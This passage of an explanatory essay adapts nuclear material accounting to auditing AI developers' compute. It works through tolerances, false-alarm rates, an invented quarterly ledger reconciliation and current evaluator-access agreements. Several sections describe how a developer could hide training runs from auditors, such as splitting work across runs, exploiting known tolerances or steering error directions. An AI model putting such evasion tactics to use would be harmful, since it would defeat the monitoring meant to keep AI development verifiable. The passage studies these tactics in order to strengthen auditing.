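1. The operator divides a plant into material balance areas and measures everything that enters or leaves each one.
2. From time to time, the operator measures all the material present, which is called taking a physical inventory.
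3. The operator compares the amount that should be there with the amount that is. The difference is the material unaccounted for.
4. The operator, the national or regional authority and the IAEA each compare this difference with its estimated uncertainty. The IAEA asks whether legitimate measurement errors could explain it.

In nuclear safeguards, material unaccounted for plays the same role as the discrepancy in a compute audit. The equivalent of the smallest significant run is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Detection goals also include a time limit, traditionally about a month for separated plutonium.

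Measurement error at a large plant can easily exceed one significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. If the rates of missed losses and false alarms are both set at 5%, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. To detect 8 kilograms, they would need a standard error of 0.03%. Twelve monthly balances, each with a standard error of 1%, would reduce the detectable loss in a month to about 22 kilograms, still nearly three significant quantities.

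This is one reason to combine accounting with other methods. The IAEA supplements accounting with containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras. It also describes near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps detailed figures for material inside the plant and makes them available almost at once, so inspectors can calculate balances more often than at the annual inventory. If the operator can't measure the material inside a piece of equipment, they must estimate it and state the uncertainty. A compute ledger that records each job as it runs would serve much the same purpose as near-real-time accountancy.

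The IAEA also distinguishes between plants that keep material as separate items, such as fuel assemblies, and plants that process it in bulk. Inspectors can count and identify items, but they have to measure bulk material, which introduces some error. A data centre has features of both. Its chips are items with serial numbers, so an auditor can work out its total capacity almost exactly. But the auditor has to estimate how much of that capacity each job needed, and this estimate has some error, as measurements of bulk material do.

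Compute auditors could also borrow the idea of balance areas. Under IAEA rules, the size of an area should depend on how accurately inspectors can establish its balance. In the invented facility with 7.2 million chip-hours a month, a 5% error in the whole balance would mean that auditors could reliably detect only an excess of about 1.2 million chip-hours or more. For a separate area of 512 chips, the same percentage error would give a threshold of about 61,000 chip-hours. A secret run the size of the example would exceed that lower threshold if the developer kept it in one area, but probably not if they spread it across all 20 areas. States can ask the IAEA to draw a special area around a commercially sensitive step, and a compute agreement could do the same for software that a developer wants to keep secret.

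Nuclear specialists have not always calculated errors in the same way. *Statistical error model based and GUM based analysis* (2022) describes discussions at a review of the international target values for measurement uncertainty in nuclear safeguards. Experts there saw a need to reconcile the methods of laboratory analysts, specialists who measure material without damaging it, and the people who evaluate inspection data. Compute auditors would need similar common targets, because two auditors could calculate the same discrepancy and still disagree about whether it exceeded the tolerance.

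### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Plutonium stays in the plant after the operator measures it, so inspectors who doubt a figure can weigh the material again. Baker and colleagues report that the IAEA commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by re-establishing a plant's physical inventory, although this is slow and expensive.

An auditor can't re-measure past chip-hours the way they could re-measure a physical stock. If they doubt last month's balance, they can check the logs, look for saved weights and re-run samples of declared work, but they can't directly measure what a chip that looked idle was doing. That evidence has to be recorded at the time, so a compute audit depends much more than a stock audit on continuous sensors and on records that the developer can't change later.

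The quantity of concern can also change faster for AI than for nuclear weapons. If someone publishes a better starting model, the compute needed to reach a given score on a coding test can fall to zero within months, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen this way. A tolerance that was strict enough at the start of an agreement may therefore soon be too loose, even if the measurements are as accurate as before.

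### The claim that auditing could limit error to 6%

Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error in a company's published compute allocation to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. This figure is a forecast for their proposed system, not an error rate measured in such audits. Whether a 6% error would be acceptable depends on the rule being enforced.

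An error of 6% would probably be small enough to confirm a large slowdown. In one version of the plan, Dean and Larsen would limit capabilities R&D to 15% of a company's compute, compared with 64% in their example of a company that is not slowing down. If the 6% refers to the company's total compute, that drop of 49 percentage points would be about eight times the error. Exact compliance would be harder to establish, because a company that declared 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than its allowance.

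The same error is much too large if the rule bans training a general agent. In the hypothetical facility, 6% of capacity is 432,000 chip-hours a month, enough for about five runs like the example, or 5.2 million chip-hours a year.

It also matters whether the 6% is a standard error or a limit on how much a cheating company could hide. If it is a standard error, the detection formula puts the smallest excess auditors could reliably find at about 20% of capacity. If it is a limit, the formula doesn't apply, because a cheating company would try to use the whole 6% every time. The errors would then all point in the same direction, so they wouldn't average out over the figures published every two weeks.

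Dean and Larsen's main worries include work on outside compute and capabilities research that a company has classified as something else. They note that either can happen without explicit deception. Auditors could repeat the same check many times and overlook the same outside contractor every time, so these problems are unlike instrument error. Power sensors would not solve the problem either. In the A100 measurements described earlier, a meter couldn't rule out undeclared work using up to about 6% of capacity, even under favourable assumptions about the chip and the hidden work.

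A separate team could test the claim by planting disguised jobs in a company's records and counting how many the auditors find. If the auditors missed six out of 100, the true miss rate for jobs of that kind could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The test would also cover only the disguises the team had thought of. Until someone runs such tests, an auditor could use 6% as a target but should not subtract it from a discrepancy as if it were a known error.

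### False alarms across thousands of chips

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce an unmanageable number of alarms when an auditor monitors every chip all the time. Kimpson's detector, which looks for undeclared work in a chip's electric current, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, a facility with 50,000 chips would have about 5,700 false alarms an hour. If each took ten minutes to investigate, about 950 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times.

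The true number could be very different, because this rate comes from a single alarm on an idle chip. Kimpson's upper bound for idle time is 0.6 false alarms an hour per chip, which would mean 30,000 an hour across 50,000 chips. The lower bound would mean about 300 an hour across the same chips. For text generation, the upper bound of 6.3 an hour per chip would mean 315,000 an hour for the facility.

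To average one false alarm a day across 50,000 chips, a detector could raise no more than one per 1.2 million chip-hours. An auditor would need about 3.6 million chip-hours without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. With sensors on all 50,000 chips, the test would take three days, but someone would have to be sure that nobody ran undeclared work during it.

Adjusting the detector might help. Kimpson tried alarm rules ranging from two flagged windows out of three to five out of five, and the detector caught every episode of hidden training. It also caught every episode when Kimpson set the threshold to flag from 1% to 10% of the calibration recordings. Across these tests, it raised no more than two false alarms during text generation and four during idle time. But raising the threshold much further could miss one disguised run, which scored only slightly above normal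 work.

The auditor may do better to look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run would use hundreds of them. Suppose the auditor divides the 50,000 chips into groups of 512 and investigates only when at least five chips in a group raise an alarm within the same ten seconds. If false alarms were independent, this rule would reduce them from about 136,000 a day to fewer than one. A developer could evade this rule by training on only four chips in each group, so the auditor would also have to look for chips that repeatedly raise alarms.

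But false alarms may not be independent. If the developer updated its serving software and the new version made chips draw current in an unfamiliar pattern, every chip running it could trigger a false alarm at once. This is another shared error, and requiring more chips to agree wouldn't remove it. The auditor would need advance notice of software changes and new recordings of permitted work.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation. The same applies to a discrepancy above the tolerance. Suppose that developers hide the smallest amount of compute the check can detect in 10 out of 1,000 declared runs, and that the check misses 5% of violations and flags 5% of honest runs. The auditor would flag nine or ten of the violations, along with about 50 honest runs. Only about one in six flagged runs would involve hidden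 compute.

An auditor could set a lower threshold for asking questions than for accusing someone. They could request more records whenever a discrepancy exceeded one standard error, which would happen in about 16% of honest runs. They could report a suspected violation only when the discrepancy exceeded three standard errors, which would happen in about 0.1% of honest runs.

### Repeated checks, and a developer who knows the tolerance

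False alarms accumulate over repeated checks as well as across chips. If an auditor checks 25 honest runs with a false-alarm rate of 5% and the errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one run will trigger an investigation. To keep that chance to about 5%, the auditor would have to reduce the rate for each run to 0.2%. With the careful estimate, the smallest detectable excess in a single run would then rise from 14,100 to 19,400 chip-hours.

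A developer can also spread hidden work over several runs. If it added 5,000 chip-hours to each of the 25 runs, each addition would be below the tolerance of 7,100, but the total would be 125,000, more than enough for the example run. The auditor should therefore also check the total discrepancy across all runs. If the 5% error were entirely random, this check would almost certainly find the 125,000 chip-hours. With the 3% shared error described above, the chance of finding them would be only about 59%.

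These calculations also assume that neither side knows the error. In practice, much of it is the auditor's uncertainty, and the developer may know the true figure. Suppose the auditor has only the rough estimate and expects the run to take 85,800 chip-hours, but the developer's software is faster and needs only 58,500. The developer can use 27,300 extra chip-hours before the discrepancy reaches zero, and another 35,300 before it reaches the tolerance. The total of 62,600 is enough to repeat the entire run with almost no risk of an alarm.

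An operator can sometimes also choose the direction of the errors. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the sensor reading from one server fits either 100 operations of type A or 200 of type B, while the reading from another fits either 200 of type A or 100 of type B. The operator declares 100 of type A on the first server and 100 of type B on the second, for a total of 200, but actually did 200 of type B on the first and 200 of type A on the second, for a total of 400. Each declaration is plausible on its own. The auditor can catch this by asking why an operator would have assigned each job to the server that was worse at it.

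Keeping the tolerance secret would help for a while, but developers could infer it from which runs led to questions. Secrecy would also make it harder for honest developers to know how carefully to keep their records. Examining a random sample of the runs that stay within the tolerance seems more reliable. If the auditor examined 10% of them, a developer that hid work in 25 such runs would have about a 93% chance of having at least one of the 25 examined, though the auditor would still have to recognise the hidden work.

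Baker and colleagues also suggest that the parties could deter repeated small violations by applying part of a penalty for an ambiguous finding, or the full penalty with some probability. However, this might also penalize an honest developer with poor records.

### Who decides how much uncertainty to accept

Governments can use statistics to calculate how much compute a given tolerance would miss, but not to decide how much they should be willing to miss. A government that fears a secret agent may accept hundreds of unnecessary investigations to prevent one miss, while a company that has to delay a product during each investigation will want far fewer.

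An article in War on the Rocks describes a dispute of this kind from the Cold War. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the agreement needed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, but the United States wanted seven.

According to the article, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The inspections themselves created opportunities for espionage. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the tests that would have required inspections.

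Compute audits similarly become more accurate as the developer gives up more secrecy. To get from the rough estimate to the careful one, the auditor needs the developer's software settings, benchmarks on its chips and logs of its speed. The War on the Rocks article warns that even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of broken or unavailable chips could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. Restricting the data to prevent this leaves more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks.

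The acceptable tolerance also depends on what a cheater would gain. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that the rules governments negotiate will depend largely on whether they can verify them. It calls for verification that can withstand deliberate cheating, especially if secret violations could give one side a strategic advantage. If a small secret run could give that advantage, even the careful estimate would be too loose. Governments could then accept more intrusive audits or choose a rule that is easier to check, such as a complete pause in training.

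The War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical agreement that would require the United States and China to declare training runs above a certain size. The parties would decide in advance what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. To check declared recipes against the compute used, they would also need to agree on acceptable false-alarm and miss rates, how to estimate errors, and how often to update the size of the smallest significant run. If they waited until the first large discrepancy, each side would already know which tolerances would clear the developer.

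## Reconciling a data centre's quarter and following up a gap

Suppose an auditor enforcing the rule against general agents has to reconcile one quarter at a developer's data centre. In this invented example, the data centre has 50,000 chips, which could provide 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. The auditor has estimated the chip time needed for the work on each line of the ledger. The estimates agree with the declared totals, but each has an error. The last column shows what the tolerance would be if only that line's error were halved.

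| Line | Declared, million chip-hours | Standard error | Error, million chip-hours | Tolerance if halved, million chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 32.0 | 4% | 1.28 | 6.3 |
| Safety monitoring | 6.0 | 10% | 0.60 | 6.5 |
| Training runs with their rollouts | 24.0 | 5% | 1.20 | 6.3 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 34.0 | 10% | 3.40 | 4.4 |
| Idle | 8.5 | 10% | 0.85 | 6.4 |
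| Unexplained | 3.5 | – | – | – |

### Interpreting a gap of 3.2%

The declared lines add up to 104.5 million chip-hours, so the gap is 3.5 million, or 3.2% of capacity. If the errors are independent, they combine to about 4 million. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, that gives a tolerance of 6.5 million, or 6% of capacity. Dean and Larsen hope strong auditing could reach the same percentage.

The gap is therefore within the tolerance. An honest developer would show a gap at least this large in about one quarter out of five. But 3.5 million chip-hours is also the output of 1,620 chips running all quarter, enough for about 41 runs like the example run. A developer that used the whole 6% tolerance could fit in about 75 such runs. Because the auditor's estimates could be wrong in either direction, the 95% range for the true unexplained amount is zero to about 11 million chip-hours.

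Experiments account for nearly three-quarters of the sum of squared errors. Many of them use new code that nobody has timed carefully. If the auditor halved the experiments' error by timing samples of the largest ones as thoroughly as final runs, the tolerance would fall to 4.4 million chip-hours, or about 51 example runs. Measuring all the other lines perfectly would lower it only to 5.6 million.

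To find a secret run labelled as an experiment, the auditor needs the register of runs and a sample weighted by chip-hours, because better timing would not expose it. A 95% chance of finding a disguised run of a million chip-hours among the 34 million would take 101 draws. At two days of expert time each, those draws would occupy three people for the quarter. The same chance of finding a run the size of the example would take nearly 1,200 draws and about 36 people.

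### Following up, cheapest checks first

A gap within the tolerance doesn't justify an accusation, but some follow-up checks impose little enough burden to do every quarter. The table lists the checks roughly in order of burden, which includes staff time, disruption and lost secrecy.

| Check | What an innocent explanation looks like | What would leave the matter unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversion and clock errors | The same mistake affects every similar entry, and the original records correct it | The developer kept only converted totals |
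| Double counting | Two entries share a job number, chips and times | Two teams claim the same chips for different work |
| Idle time booked as use | A team reserved chips and left them waiting at idle power | Nobody outside the company measured the power |
| Missing jobs | Messages written at the time describe the work | The chips drew working power and left no records |
| Sampled runs | Code, data and checkpoints fit the register, including dated changes of plan | Checkpoints are missing, or the code could serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose |
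| Sample re-execution | A mismatch disappears when the auditor corrects a software setting | There is no saved checkpoint to start from |
| Interviews | Separate accounts agree on details the auditor had not mentioned | The company chose the witnesses, or the person who ran the job has left |
| Outside inspection | Chips, power cables and storage match the inventory | Someone could have copied weights to another site |

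At the invented site, the auditor first checks the units. The site's 2,000 older chips spent 3.2 million chip-hours serving customers. The serving team recorded this as 2.4 million H100-equivalent hours, but the capacity figure counts every chip equally, whatever its type. Restoring the original hours accounts for 800,000 chip-hours of the gap.

Another 500,000 chip-hours of the gap come from how jobs are dated. The scheduler assigns each job to the quarter in which it ends, so it counted all of a 5,000-chip training run in the next quarter, even though the run started 100 hours before this one closed. The auditor moves those chip-hours back and checks that the next quarter's ledger falls by the same amount. They also check jobs that were already running when the quarter began, because hours from the previous quarter may have been counted in this one. Even a one-hour daylight saving error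 would shift the total by 50,000 chip-hours, more than half an example run.

The next correction raises the gap from 2.2 million to 2.8 million chip-hours. The customer line includes 600,000 chip-hours for safety classifiers that the monitoring line also lists, so the auditor removes the duplicate. Auditors should finish all the checks on records even if the gap already looks small enough, because they could otherwise miss corrections like this one.

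Power readings then show that chips reserved for experiments sat idle for 1.2 million chip-hours. Moving these hours to the idle line doesn't change the gap, but it changes what the auditor has to prove. Given the uncertainty in measuring idle energy with a power meter, 1.2 million idle chip-hours could in the worst case hide three example runs.

The search for missing jobs compares the chips' power use with the scheduler's list. Engineers had tested a new network on 10,000 chips for 130 hours and started the test by hand, so the scheduler never recorded it. Their messages from that week describe the test, which accounts for 1.3 million chip-hours. The ledger now looks like this:

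| Line | Declared, million chip-hours | Corrected, million chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 32.0 | 32.2 |
| Safety monitoring | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Training runs with their rollouts | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 34.0 | 32.8 |
| Idle | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Network test | – | 1.3 |
| Unexplained | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Short breaks between jobs account for 600,000 of the remaining 1.5 million chip-hours, or about eight minutes per chip per day. Software needs time to start up and clear memory, so this is a plausible overhead. The other 900,000 chip-hours come from 1,500 chips that drew working power for 25 days without any job on record. The developer tells the auditor that it lost the records while moving to a new scheduler. It says the job was a failed attempt to improve its theorem prover, and that it kept no weights.

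The auditor next draws the sample of experiments. One of them started from a checkpoint that no recorded run produced. The checkpoint's date matches the last of the 25 days. Somebody kept weights, so that part of the developer's explanation is false.

Re-running part of the missing job would show whether its declared tasks produce the same weights, but the developer has only the final checkpoint. The auditor would have to repeat all 900,000 chip-hours to reproduce it. If the developer had saved regular checkpoints, re-running one short stretch would have been enough for a first test. The auditor can still test the final checkpoint on office-computer tasks. If it does far better on them than the declared theorem prover, that is much stronger evidence of forbidden training than the missing hours were.

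Interviews work better at this stage than at the beginning, because there are now dates and documents to compare with what people remember. The auditor would talk separately to whoever launched the job, whoever was on call that month and the team that moved the scheduler. An outside inspection comes last. Inspectors can count the chips, install their own meters and search the storage for copies of the weights, but they can't observe what the 1,500 chips did two months earlier.

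A site this large would produce far more records than a small team could read, so the auditor would probably use AI agents to sort them. The outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An agent's list of suspicious jobs is a useful start, but a person should check each job against the original record before it goes into a finding.

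### Writing the finding

The auditor should classify each block of chip-hours separately, because one verdict on the whole quarter would hide the most important part. Four classes cover most cases:

| Class | Requirement | At the invented site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounted for | Evidence beyond the developer's word connects the hours to declared work | The network test, if the power and network records match the messages |
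| Unexplained but within tolerance | No good evidence either way, and measurement error could cover it | The short breaks between jobs |
| Unexplained and above tolerance | Too large for measurement error | The 25 days on 1,500 chips |
| Contradicted by evidence | A record conflicts with something the developer declared | The statement that the job left no weights |

The 900,000 chip-hours count as above tolerance even though they are less than 1% of the site's capacity. They are 28% of what those 1,500 chips could provide in the quarter, and a 6% tolerance for that group would be about 194,000 chip-hours. The auditor should normally choose such groups in advance, because anyone who checks enough groups will find some that exceed the tolerance by chance. This matters less here because the job records are missing altogether.

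A contradiction can matter more than a large unexplained total. It may involve few chip-hours, but it casts doubt on other statements that rest on the developer's word. It can still be an honest mistake, so the finding should describe the conflict without guessing at the motive:

> For 25 days, 1,500 chips drew power at working levels, a total of 900,000 chip-hours, but the ledger lists no job for them. The developer stated that the job left no weights, but a later experiment started from a checkpoint dated to the job's last day. We have not established what the job trained. We asked for the scheduler's backup files but did not receive them.

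The auditor has examined only a sample of the 32.8 million chip-hours of experiments, so most of them can't be classed as "accounted for" without qualification. The finding should give the sample's size, the smallest disguised run that sampling would probably have caught and the reviewers' estimated chance of recognising such a run. It should also state the tolerance, the errors it is based on and the date of the latest estimate of the smallest significant run.

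Confidentiality will limit what the auditor can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good model for handling this. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, and that METR's team disagreed on some points.

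In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR separated non-public evidence into internal documents, written answers and interviews, and tried to mark the conclusions that relied on it. A compute auditor could do the same for every block of hours. If the company redacts the chip-hours, the auditor should still be able to publish the class, because readers who see only "a small discrepancy" can't compare it with the smallest significant run.

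### Who should decide on escalation

The auditor should be able to carry out every check up to re-execution without asking permission each time. If the developer refuses a record or misses a deadline, the hours stay unexplained and the auditor records the refusal in the finding. The auditor should report anything above tolerance or contradicted by evidence to the company's board and, at the same time, to the regulator or treaty body behind the rule. That authority should decide on inspections and penalties, and the company shouldn't decide whether its own explanation is good enough.

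Under the arrangements in place at the end of 2026, findings go no further than the company's board. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, each participating company works with an outside auditor or evaluator and designates an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee receives the reports and has to make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method.

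Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how an outside assessor can escalate a dispute with an AI company. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is one of four organisations that OpenAI chose in November as embedded assessors, meaning outsiders who work inside the company. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee receives the unredacted report.

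But OpenAI decides whether to grant any extra access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A secretly trained agent would probably be an internal model, so an auditor working under these terms could tell the committee about it, but not the public. Transluce can still publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

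### What access the follow-up needs

An auditor following up a gap must be able to examine whatever records turn out to be relevant. OpenAI's other agreements have narrower scopes. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and can sample its checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Those are many of the records an auditor would need to check one recipe. To reconcile the whole facility, the auditor would also need the scheduler's records, power readings and chip inventory for every other job.

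ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's general list of what assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation. The list includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, but none of those three facility-wide records.

Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him and reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research's assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said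 that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In the invented case, an engineer might tell the auditor that the 1,500 chips had trained an agent. Without confirmation from the company, the auditor would need the checkpoint or another record before publishing the claim. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

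Anthropic offers broader access, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to systems as its own risk assessment teams. News reports differ on whether model architecture is excluded, which matters for compute audits. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead reports that Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged information and some architecture details from publications.

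If METR can see the architecture but not publish it, an auditor with the same access could calculate a run's expected compute and report the result. An auditor who can't see the architecture wouldn't know the number of active parameters or the attention design, so they couldn't check the recipe's FLOP independently. An auditor barred from seeing customer data couldn't read sampled requests to find out whether they came from customers or were disguised rollouts.

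Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly, so even a friendly audit might publish few chip-hour figures. METR's access is the highest of three tiers Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, so that tier would be unsuitable for following up a gap.

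An auditor who might lose other business by reporting a contradiction has a reason to call it unexplained instead. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties. Paying auditors through a regulator, with money from a levy on all developers, would weaken the incentive to avoid reporting contradictions.

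Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. A compute ledger is closer to such a claim than most statements about AI safety, since it lists specific chips, times and jobs. But the ledger would have to exist before anyone could audit it, and current agreements mostly concern how models behave.

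The auditor also needs enough time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the nonprofit SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days and got four, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary. Four days might be enough to correct the units and dates in the invented ledger. Tracing the missing job would take weeks, so the agreement should let the auditor stay until every block above tolerance has an explanation or a written refusal. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power over evaluators, and he wants the law to set how extensive evaluations must be.
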